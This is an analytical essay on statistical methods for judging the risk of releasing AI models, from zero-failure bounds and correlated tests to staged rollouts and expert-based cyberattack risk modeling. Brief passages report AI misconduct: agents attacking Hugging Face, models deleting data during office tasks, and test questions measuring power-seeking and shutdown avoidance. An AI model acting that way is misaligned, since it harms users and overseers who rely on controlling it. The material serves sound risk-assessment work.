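If a developer believes its system has a 50 per cent chance of being free of faults that could cause a disaster, it can extend exposure a fifth beyond its disaster-free record and be 95 per cent confident of avoiding a disaster. If the added exposure is 100 times as large as the record, almost all the confidence has to come from the developer's prior belief.

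In one of their examples, a company wants 90 per cent confidence that its test cars will cause no accident, and its prior confidence of 80 per cent allows $k = 3$. It drives one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If those 13 car-months pass without an accident, it may continue for another 39, which takes nine cars a little over four months. The company is confident only that the accident rate is low, not that the cars are faultless, but over such a short period the difference is negligible.

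We have to measure exposure by use rather than time. With $k = 5$, one safe year justifies five more if the number of cars stays the same. If the fleet grows by the same number of cars every month from the start, it justifies less than a year and a half more. A popular AI model could reach the limit even sooner.

The risk also accumulates over repeated steps. Starting from even odds, increasing total exposure by a fifth ten times multiplies it by about six, and the worst-case chance of at least one disaster over the ten steps is 35 per cent. A developer that checks only whether each step stays within its 5 per cent limit would miss this.

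The argument works only if the probability of failure stays constant and future use resembles past use. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may hold for a vehicle in a mine or factory, but only between upgrades for cars sold to the public. They also doubt that a complex system built on machine learning could have a substantial chance of being fault-free. The simplest version of their argument requires a record with no accidents, because one accident proves that the system has a fault and reduces confidence to zero.

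*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) also derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure. None of these calculations can justify the first step, because there is no record yet, so the people exposed to that step rely entirely on the developer's prior confidence.

### When more clean tests reduce confidence

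The calculations so far treat each test or period of use as independent of the others. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that even a small doubt about independence can reverse the effect of a clean record.

One model has two unknown quantities, the probability that a test fails and the probability that another failure follows a failure. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster. With perfect correlation, either every test fails or none does.

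In one example, an assessor is 75 per cent confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and has to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Suppose the assessor also thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that test results are positively correlated. In the worst case, that entire 5 per cent is the probability that the system fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands and its test results are perfectly correlated.

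| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with a 5% suspicion of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

A system that fails once in 100,000 demands would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300,000 independent tests without a failure. A clean record from such a system is therefore a reason to suspect the tests. They may be easier than real use, or the assessor may not be detecting failures. Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that the tests can detect a problem.

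Confidence doesn't collapse if the system might be perfect, since a perfect system would always have a clean record. If the assessor starts out 70 per cent confident that the system is perfect, with the same 5 per cent suspicion, that confidence levels off at 93 per cent. To become more confident, the assessor would need evidence about the tests.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, get the same result with a richer model. They consider software that monitors a self-driving car and decides when to intervene. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence in the monitor rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. How soon it falls depends on the strength of the doubt.

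The paper mainly concerns records that count failures without giving their type. For example, a monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose an assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions, and one error then occurs after 900 billion clean decisions. If the assessor knows the error's type, restoring the earlier confidence can take about 10 trillion more clean decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as an analysis that ignores types would require.

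The difference arises because a good monitor might be extremely unlikely to make one of the two errors. If, for all the assessor knows, a good monitor never misses a danger, a single miss is decisive evidence that the monitor isn't good, and no number of later successes restores confidence. An AI incident record that contains only the fact that a safeguard failed could produce false reassurance in the same way.

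Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods between major updates. They also point out that a failure rate has to be linked to severity before it can be used to assess the safety of the whole vehicle.

### Carrying evidence to a new version or setting

Releases of frontier models usually involve a new system, so we need to know how much of the old record still applies. Zhao and colleagues relate the new version to the old one with a single number, $\phi$, which is the confidence that the new version is no worse.

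Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough in the earlier example to reach 95 per cent confidence. The new version then needs the following:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the analyst is 80 per cent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version has to drive more than twice as far as the old one did. It needs the extra distance, even though the old record counts as evidence for it, because the analyst began with a 90 per cent prior belief that the old version met the engineers' target and has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

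A longer record for the old version can't make up for this. In the worst case with $\phi = 0.8$, confidence in the new version before it has driven a mile never exceeds 78 per cent, however far the old one has driven. A developer about to release a model is in the same position, because the new version has no record.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give an invented example of the same car driven in different seasons. Difficult conditions make up 14 per cent of driving scenarios in winter and 9 per cent in summer. They use this difference to support 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They aim to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

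After 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence is 0.844 without any winter data and 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. By the paper's calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios have about the same effect as 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as winter data accumulate. The stated conditions permit a prior that gives 0.827 instead of 0.844, so the exact figures may be too high for a true worst case. The paper omits the proof and leaves changes to the system itself, such as software updates, for future work.

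A frontier developer could meet the "no worse than before" premise most easily by adding safeguards to an existing model, or by offering the same model to customers with less dangerous uses. Usage logs could then take the place of the weather statistics. Moving from vetted customers to the general public makes the setting worse. Attackers, unlike the weather, also look for the conditions in which a system fails.

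The premise is much harder to defend for a more capable AI model, because it has to hold for harm as well as for the safeguards. In the earlier model of misuse, expected harm rises by half if a new AI model halves the share of attempts that pass the safeguards but triples the success rate of those that do. Sometimes the safeguards or the AI model's conduct also get worse, as with OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

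A run of improvements doesn't establish the premise either. Zhao and colleagues stress that a system can become safer on average while some updates make it more dangerous, and the latest update is the one that matters. If ten updates in a row had not made the system more dangerous, the zero-event bound would still allow a chance of up to 26 per cent that the next one would. Even that bound applies only if the next update resembles the previous ten.

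Zhao and colleagues also object to using more frequent minor events as a substitute measure for rare accidents. Companies that test self-driving cars report how often a human driver takes over. Some drivers intervene needlessly, and others fail to notice a danger that happens to end well. Drivers may also pay less attention as the car improves, and take over less often for that reason. The number of dangerous requests that an AI model blocks is equally ambiguous. It falls when fewer people try to misuse the model, but also when the filter misses more dangerous requests.

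Models that run on their developer's servers have a partial counterpart to the safe-stop mechanism. The developer can cut off access to them, and can test this cutoff thoroughly no matter what the models can do.

### Disasters that would have ended the record

Some disasters may be missing from a record because nobody would have survived to write it, an idea known as the anthropic shadow. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies this idea to fears that experiments with particle colliders might destroy the Earth. The paper argues that survival alone can't show that such disasters are rare, because any observer will find that their own species has survived so far.

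*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model and defines an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure it. The calculation is simple for a single period. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 10 per cent, and observers survive it 20 per cent of the time. Among histories that still have observers, the share with a disaster is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.022.$$

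Observers who treated this share as the true probability would underestimate the risk by a factor of 4.6. If nobody ever survived a disaster, no observer's record would contain one, however probable disasters were.

Critics reply that survival is itself evidence of a lower risk, because observers facing a 10 per cent chance of extinction per period would have only a 4 per cent chance of surviving 30 periods. On this view, the ordinary zero-event bound applies. The two sides disagree about whether observers may treat their own existence as an outcome that could have been different, or must take it as given before they look at the data.

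*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes an upper limit that avoids the problem, but the limit applies only to cosmic disasters whose frequency doesn't depend on human activity, so it can't be used for AI releases.

A more ordinary version of the effect occurs in surveys of companies. Suppose five of 100 developers each cause a disaster, and four of those five then close. A survey of the remaining 96 would find one disaster, a rate of about 1 per cent instead of 5. Analysts can correct this error by tracing the companies that closed, but no one could make such a correction after a disaster that left no survivors.

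For extinction-level risks from AI, the philosophical dispute makes little practical difference so far. If the critics are right, 30 releases without a disaster put an upper limit of 9.5 per cent on the probability per release, and if they are wrong, the record sets no upper limit.

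## Adding observations through testing and staged release

A developer can collect more data without waiting for more history by testing a model before release, or by releasing it to only some users at first and watching what happens. Either method can produce thousands of observations within days, but only of things that a developer can repeat.

| What the developer repeats | What it can learn | What it can miss |
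|---|---|---|
| The model's responses to a query | How often the model gives a bad output | What people do with the output |
| Users, chosen at random | How access affects harm to or by each user | Harm that depends on how many others have access |
| Regions | Harm that spreads within a region | Harm that crosses borders |
| Time slots | Effects that fade quickly | Effects that last |

The first column does not include society's response to a release. Attackers, defenders and rival developers cannot unlearn what a model can do, so a full release cannot be repeated from the same starting point and provides only one observation of how they respond.

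### Forecasting rare outputs

A bad output that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 queries, but a service that handles a billion queries a day will produce about 1,000 of them daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such outputs from small tests. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the behavior in question. This probability is informative even when every response in the test was harmless, because a query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

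Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The method forecasts how high these will go when there are more queries:

1. Draw a sample of test queries and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
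4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$ to forecast the highest score among $n$ queries, and convert it back to a probability.

If $\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches, the line has the form

$$\psi(n) = c + k \log n.$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, in which the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises.

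Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-3}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-2}$. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 3 to 2, and on the fitted line it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The highest elicitation probability would be about $10^{-1.33}$, or 5 per cent, among 10,000 queries and 13 per cent among 100,000. Small measurement errors grow as the forecast extends to more queries. If the second measurement had been 2 per cent instead of 1, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 29 per cent.

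For misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, which included smaller tests, 72 per cent were.

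The straight-line method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. This difference matters for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. But the straight-line method's average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some of its forecasts must have been very far off.

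The method also worked for forecasting a model's own misconduct, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that gave the model a job, and forecast how likely it was to choose the bad option in multiple-choice questions. The average error on individual questions was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

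All the checks involved deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. Extending the line from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, but checking it is impractical.

### Estimating the risk of a single query

Measuring a small elicitation probability takes many responses, so Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful response, which takes little compute. That probability leaves out responses that give the same information in different words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful response, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

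They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful responses more often, then reweight its responses to correct for the change. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of response $x$ under the real model and $Q(x)$ its probability under the unsafe one, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ responses from the unsafe version, the estimate is

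$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

This is the same idea as reweighting past decisions by their propensity. Suppose one in 10,000 of the real model's responses is harmful, compared with one in ten of the unsafe version's. Among 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 responses from the real model, there would be a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful response.

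Angell and colleagues show that testing only one response per query can be misleading. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without trying to bypass the safeguards. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked once, and to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 tries. Another model looked slightly less safe than Llama in small samples but safer after 1,000 tries per request, so a short test can also rank models in the wrong order.

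Rewording a request can also change the probability of a harmful response. An AI system rewrote most of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised the estimated probability from 0.02 per cent to 45 per cent. A developer that tests only one wording therefore learns little about the request in general.

Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. The test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split could put versions of the same request in both. Their method needs access to the model's weights and another AI model to judge which responses are harmful. They did not test longer conversations or models that reason before they answer.

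### Why a forecast of outputs is not a forecast of harm

Both methods assume that test queries come from the same source as the queries after release. This assumption fails if attackers change their approach when one fails, or if customers find new uses for the model. Suppose the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries is forecast to be 13 per cent, and an attacker then finds a wording that works half the time and posts it online. Even if the forecast was right for the original kind of query, it doesn't cover the new wording that thousands of people are now using.

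A small trial with real users would provide more realistic queries than a language model can write. But those queries would still come from before the full release, and people who get around a safeguard during the trial may keep their method secret until they can use it more widely.

The forecasts also concern a different quantity from expected harm. The highest elicitation probability describes one query, and the chance of at least one bad output is close to 100 per cent whether a model produces ten or 10,000. Expected harm depends on the total:

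$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, s_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$ and $s_i$ the average damage if the model gives a bad response to it. Tests of the model can help estimate $p_i$ but say almost nothing about $s_i$. A response that repeats what any library holds may do no damage, while one that supplies the missing step in an attack may do a great deal. If $s_i$ is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, reducing the error in $p_i$ from a factor of ten to a factor of two barely helps.

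### Randomising users and time slots

To measure damage, a developer has to let people use the model. In a randomised rollout, the developer gives a new version to users picked at random and compares them with the rest. Apart from access, the two groups differ only by chance, and the developer knows each user's exact probability of receiving the new version (the propensity).

Detecting a change in the rate of a rare harm requires very large groups. Suppose one user in 100,000 comes to harm each month with the old version and the new one doubles that rate. The developer would need about 2.4 million users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in a month.

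The comparison can also fail because users affect one another. Suppose 10 per cent of users get a new model, and some use it for scams that affect all users equally, raising average harm per user from 1 to 1.5. Users with and without the model then both average 1.5, so the trial shows no effect. If harm grows in proportion to access, a full release would raise the average to 6.

If the developer can trace scams to accounts, it could instead count the harm that each group causes. Or it could randomise whole regions, chosen so that most victims live in the same region as the scammer. This works less well for cyberattacks, which cross borders easily. A country also has few regions to compare.

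Another option is to switch a feature on and off for everyone at random times. Ham and colleagues describe how ride-sharing companies test prices this way. High prices lead some passengers to wait, which raises demand in the next time slot, so one setting affects the results for the other.

Longer slots reduce this problem. In the earlier example of carry-over, opening a model added 2 to harm in the same month and 3 in the next, so comparing single months captured only the 2. If the developer tosses a coin once every three months and ignores the first month of each slot, average harm in the remaining months is 7 when the model is open and 2 when it is restricted, which gives the full effect of 5. But three years of data then contain only 12 coin tosses. If attackers keep what they found while the feature was on, no slot is long enough to remove the carry-over.

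A developer that sees harm during a trial will want to stop it early, but checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. According to Ham and colleagues, someone who runs a test at the 10 per cent level after every new observation has about a 70 per cent chance of a false alarm within 500 observations. They use wider intervals, called confidence sequences, that have a chosen probability of containing the true effect at every check, so the developer can stop at any time.

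With this method, Netflix could have ended one harmful trial of 30,000 people after the first 100. Stopping this early is possible only when harm is common and shows up immediately, and no stopping rule works until someone notices the harm. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened.

### Bounds for an updated model

By the time a trial ends, the developer may have a newer model. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) examines what a trial of earlier models can show about an update that was not in the trial, using the example of software that alerts doctors to patients at risk. The results may not apply to the updated model, because doctors respond differently to a model they trust more, and because the new model may raise alerts for patients who never received one in the trial.

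Their bounds require several conditions:

- Chance decided which version each hospital or user group received, and a version affects outcomes only through its outputs and its overall performance.
- For the same output, better performance never makes the outcome worse.
- There is a neutral output, such as no alert, after which people act as they would without the model.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

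For each kind of patient, the analyst looks for a trialled model that gave the same output as the new one. If that model performed worse than the new one, its results give a lower bound on the outcome, and if it performed better, they give an upper bound. The results give an exact figure if the two models performed equally well or if the output is neutral. If there is no such model, the analyst has to use the minimum and maximum possible outcomes as the bounds.

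Chen and Oberst simulate a trial with four equally large groups of patients. One trialled model raises alerts for the second group, another does so for the third and fourth, and a control never raises any. They then consider two updates. Calculating the results from their assumptions, without sampling error, gives:

| Update | Accuracy | True survival rate | Bounds from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
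| Alerts for groups 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| Alerts for groups 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

The more accurate update leads to far more deaths. It raises alerts for the first group, whose members are most likely to fall ill, but these alerts help little because doctors are presumably already watching such obvious cases. The trial shows that the less accurate update is better, because its lower bound exceeds the more accurate update's upper bound. The more accurate update has wide bounds because nobody in the first group received an alert during the trial.

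Chen and Oberst recommend trialling several models with different outputs. This leaves fewer such gaps and makes it possible to partially check the conditions. For example, when two models give the same output for the same kind of patient, outcomes should be no worse under the better model.

For a general-purpose AI model, a refusal could serve as the neutral output. The condition on performance is harder to meet, since an attacker does more damage with a better model. A model with a new ability also produces outputs that no earlier model gave. If one output in 10,000 is of a new kind, and each of these could cause anything from 0 to a million units of harm, the upper and lower bounds on average harm per output are at least 100 units apart.

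### The size of the first stage

Staged release can serve as an experiment on the release itself. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model the choice of how many people to include. In the first of two periods, the developer releases an AI model either to everyone or to a limited number of users ("beta testing"). In the second, the developer either releases the model to everyone or withdraws it.

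Let $N$ be the number of potential users and $\mu$ the number in the test. The test reveals information about the model's harm with probability

$$\pi(\mu) = \left(\frac{\mu}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } \mu < \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of users that guarantees an informative test and $\alpha$, which is below 1, determines how quickly the chance rises. If an immediate full release would do more harm than good on average, the best test size is

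$$\mu^* = \kappa\left(\frac{\alpha \Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},$$

up to a maximum of $\kappa$. The ratio $\Lambda$ compares the expected gain per user from an informed decision later with the expected loss per test user now.

Suppose a model has a million potential users. With probability 0.2 it brings a net benefit of 0.5 per user, and otherwise a net loss of 1.375, for an average loss of 1. An informative test would allow the developer to release the model only in the good case, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per user. If both periods count equally, $\Lambda$ is 0.1. With $\kappa$ = 100,000 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the best test has 25,000 users and a 50 per cent chance of being informative. The test itself reduces welfare by 25,000 units on average, and the expected gain from the later release is 50,000.

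A developer that ignores most of the harm to others will see a higher $\Lambda$. If it sees 0.2 instead of 0.1, it will test the model on 100,000 people. That test is certain to be informative, but society loses as much from it as it gains, 100,000 units, so testing has no net benefit. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes on harm can't generally correct this when regulators don't know how dangerous the developer believes its model to be. In their framework, the regulator can reach the best outcome by limiting the size of the test and then deciding itself whether to allow full release.

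These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that withdrawing the model ends all its effects, which is false for published weights. Another is that harm in the test is proportional to the number of users, though a single malicious user might be enough for a disaster. The formula also can't be used to decide how long to test, because it assumes that learning depends only on the number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues do allow for a difference between short-run and long-run harm, so even an informative test leaves some uncertainty.

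### GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in four stages in 2019, publishing the weights of a small version in February and of larger ones in May, August and November. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior), about 12 times as many as the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman and colleagues, explains that OpenAI wanted time between stages to study risks and benefits.

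Each stage could reveal how people used the versions already published and how well software could detect text those versions generated, but not what people would do with the next, more capable version. OpenAI could have stopped after any stage, but it could not have taken back a published version.

When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is weak evidence of safety, because people who ran GPT-2 on their own computers left no usage logs for OpenAI to check. Two outside researchers had already published their own model of about the same size in August. After that, nobody could attribute a change in the amount of machine-written misinformation to OpenAI's decisions alone.

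OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 in stages that differed in who had access and to which abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that internal tests had led the company to conclude on 6 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the purpose was to let businesses address vulnerabilities. Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended access to ChatGPT's Business and Pro customers a day later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers.

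| Stage | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | The model's abilities, and unauthorised actions in tests | How outsiders would misuse it |
| Limited set of organisations | Technical faults, and legitimate work that the safeguards block | How attackers would respond |
| Paying customers | Attempts at misuse, and ways around the safeguards | Harm without those safeguards |
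| Testers with the strongest cyber features | What those features do in trusted hands | Harm if everyone had them |

OpenAI distinguishes between harm from malicious users and harm from the model's own unauthorised actions, and notes that unauthorised actions can also occur during internal development. Internal tests and use by trusted organisations can therefore provide evidence about the model's own conduct. They provide much less evidence about malicious users, because OpenAI chose participants who were unlikely to be malicious.

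One such internal test compared how often models did something unintended, such as deleting data, during office work. OpenAI reports that Astra did so 89 per cent less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The total number of unintended outcomes also depends on how many tasks the model is given. If customers gave Astra ten times as many tasks as they gave Sol, there would be about 10 per cent more unintended outcomes, provided the test resembled their work.

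The first outside stage lasted about a day before more customers got access, which was too short to test for harm. If incidents take a week to discover on average, and the chance of discovery is the same every day, then by the end of the stage OpenAI would have noticed only 13 per cent of the incidents that began at its start. A day may still give defenders a small head start, even if OpenAI learns nothing from the stage.

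As far as its announcements show, OpenAI also did not choose the first organisations at random, so comparing them with later customers would mix the effect of access with differences between the groups. It could have given a randomly chosen half of the suitable organisations access two weeks before the rest. That would have measured how early access affects an organisation's own security, such as how many flaws it repairs. It would not have shown how attackers respond once anyone can pay for the model, because they respond to the release as a whole, regardless of which organisations had access first.

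## Choosing a release policy when the history does not settle its harm

Even after trials, a developer has to choose a release policy without knowing how much harm a full release would do. It can start with the range of harm consistent with its record, then narrow that range using assumptions or evidence from elsewhere.

### Bounds from the record

Suppose harm in any period lies between 0 and 100 and does not depend on the policy in earlier periods. A developer opened its model in 90 per cent of past periods, with an average harm of 5, and restricted it in the other 10 per cent, with an average harm of 3.

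If the developer had always opened the model, the periods in which it really did so would have contributed 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to average harm. Nobody knows what opening would have done in the remaining periods, so their average could be anything from 0 to 100. Average harm would therefore have been between

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 4.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 100 = 14.5.$$

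The same reasoning gives a range of 0.3 to 90.3 for restriction, because the outcome under restriction is missing for 90 per cent of periods. Charles Manski developed this approach, which economists call partial identification because the data narrow down a quantity without determining its exact value. Ten times as many periods in the same proportions would not narrow either range.

We can narrow the ranges of possible harm by assuming that restricting the model does not raise harm in any period. Restriction would then have led to an average harm of at most 5 in the open periods, and opening the model would have led to an average of at least 3 in the restricted periods.

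| Average past harm | No further assumption | Restriction never raises harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always open | 4.5 to 14.5 | 4.8 to 14.5 |
| Always restricted | 0.3 to 90.3 | 0.3 to 4.8 |
| Extra harm from opening | −85.8 to 14.2 | 0 to 14.2 |

The narrower ranges depend heavily on this assumption, which could be false. Restriction may keep a model from defenders who would have used it to repair security flaws, or send customers to a rival with weaker safeguards. If either happened in even a few periods, the ranges might not contain the true value.

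### Choosing with a range instead of a number

Restriction also loses benefits. If it loses 3 units per period, the total loss from always restricting is 3.3 to 93.3 without the assumption and 3.3 to 7.8 with it. The total loss from always opening is the harm alone.

Under a worst-case rule, the developer chooses the policy with the lower maximum loss, while under minimax regret, the developer chooses the one with the lower maximum regret. Regret from opening is largest when its extra harm is 14.2, because restricting would then have been better by 14.2 − 3 = 11.2. Regret from restricting is largest when opening would have added no harm or even reduced it.

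| | No further assumption | Restriction never raises harm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost, open | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Highest cost, restricted | 93.3 | 7.8 |
| Largest regret, open | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Largest regret, restricted | 88.8 | 3.0 |

Both rules favour opening without the assumption and restriction with it. Restriction looks very bad in the first column mainly because the developer rarely tried it. A cautious rule can therefore favour the familiar policy even when that policy is the more dangerous one.

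The worst-case rule and minimax regret can also disagree. Suppose restriction gave up 8 units of benefit instead of 3 and never raised harm. Its highest loss would be 12.8, below the 14.5 for opening, so the worst-case rule would select restriction. But its largest regret would be 8, compared with 6.2 for opening, so minimax regret would select opening.

To calculate expected harm, a developer must assign weights to the possibilities inside the range. Two developers with the same record can therefore choose different policies. One that fills every gap with the observed averages of 5 and 3 estimates that opening the model adds 2 in harm, which is less than the benefit of 3, so it opens the model. Another that assumes restriction never raises harm and takes the midpoint of each unknown average estimates an extra harm of 7.1, so it restricts the model.

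When partial release is possible, it is often the minimax-regret choice. Suppose harm and benefit are both proportional to the share of users with access, and restriction never raises harm. Opening the model to 21 per cent of users reduces the largest regret to 2.4, compared with 3 for full restriction. Manski has recommended this kind of diversification for public policy, partly because it produces evidence about both options. This approach does not work for published weights, because the developer cannot limit access to a fifth of users.

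These figures all describe average harm in the past. To apply them to the next release, the developer has to assume that the next model's harm will fall in the same range as that average. The cap of 100 is also an assumption. If the worst possible harm were 1,000, the extra harm from opening could be as high as 104, even with the same recorded outcomes.

### Building a scenario model

Information about how harm comes about can replace some of these assumptions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that an analyst needs both scenarios and estimates, because estimates without scenarios miss ways in which harm can arise, and scenarios without estimates cannot settle trade-offs. A method from the research organisation SaferAI, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk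 Modeling*, combines the two in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. The categories suggested for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, from which the analyst picks a small set that is plausible and varied.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the stages of an attack, and the damage if all stages succeed.
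3. Estimate each of these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose test results that indicate how much an AI model could help, usually scores on benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers, with their uncertainty, into a distribution of annual harm.

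For one scenario, expected annual harm is

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k \times \text{damage per success},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that stage $i$ succeeds, given that the stage before it did. Suppose 50 criminal groups make ten attempts each, an attack has three stages with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and a success costs the victim $200,000. Then 50 attacks succeed per year and do $10 million of damage.

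If AI raises each of the six factors by 20 per cent, the total roughly triples, to $30 million. An expert who overestimates every factor by 20 per cent will also roughly triple the estimate. Breaking a risk into factors makes each one easier to judge, but small errors in the same direction multiply.

This affects how analysts should combine experts' estimates. Suppose one expert thinks AI leaves all six factors unchanged, and another thinks it multiplies each by 1.5. Multiplying the factors together gives totals of 1 and 11.4 times the baseline, which average 6.2. Averaging the experts' answers for each factor first would give 1.25 per factor and a total of only 3.8. In SaferAI's simulation, each random draw takes all its factors from a single expert, which keeps that expert's answers together.

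### The cyberattack estimates

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They take the stages of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

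For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 such judgements per round.

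This took too long to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so a language model simulated five cybersecurity experts to produce those estimates. On the scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

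In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. The exceptions were espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation is that AI tools hinder skilled attackers. Another is that the apparent fall in risk is an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which removed rare large values and lowered the average.

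Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They leave out improvements in defence and don't model how a higher chance of success might attract more attackers. They also think experts who estimate an average are likely to neglect rare, extreme losses.

For a release decision, the model's most important omission is attackers' access to the AI. The model assumes that they can use it without limits, so it does not distinguish open from restricted release. The paper suggests adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the invented example, AI added $20 million to a baseline of $10 million. If attackers could obtain only a quarter of that increase under restricted release, and had no equally good alternative, expected damage would be $15 million, compared with $30 million under open release. The estimate of that fraction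 would then matter as much as the whole analysis of the attack itself.

### Pricing imagined disasters

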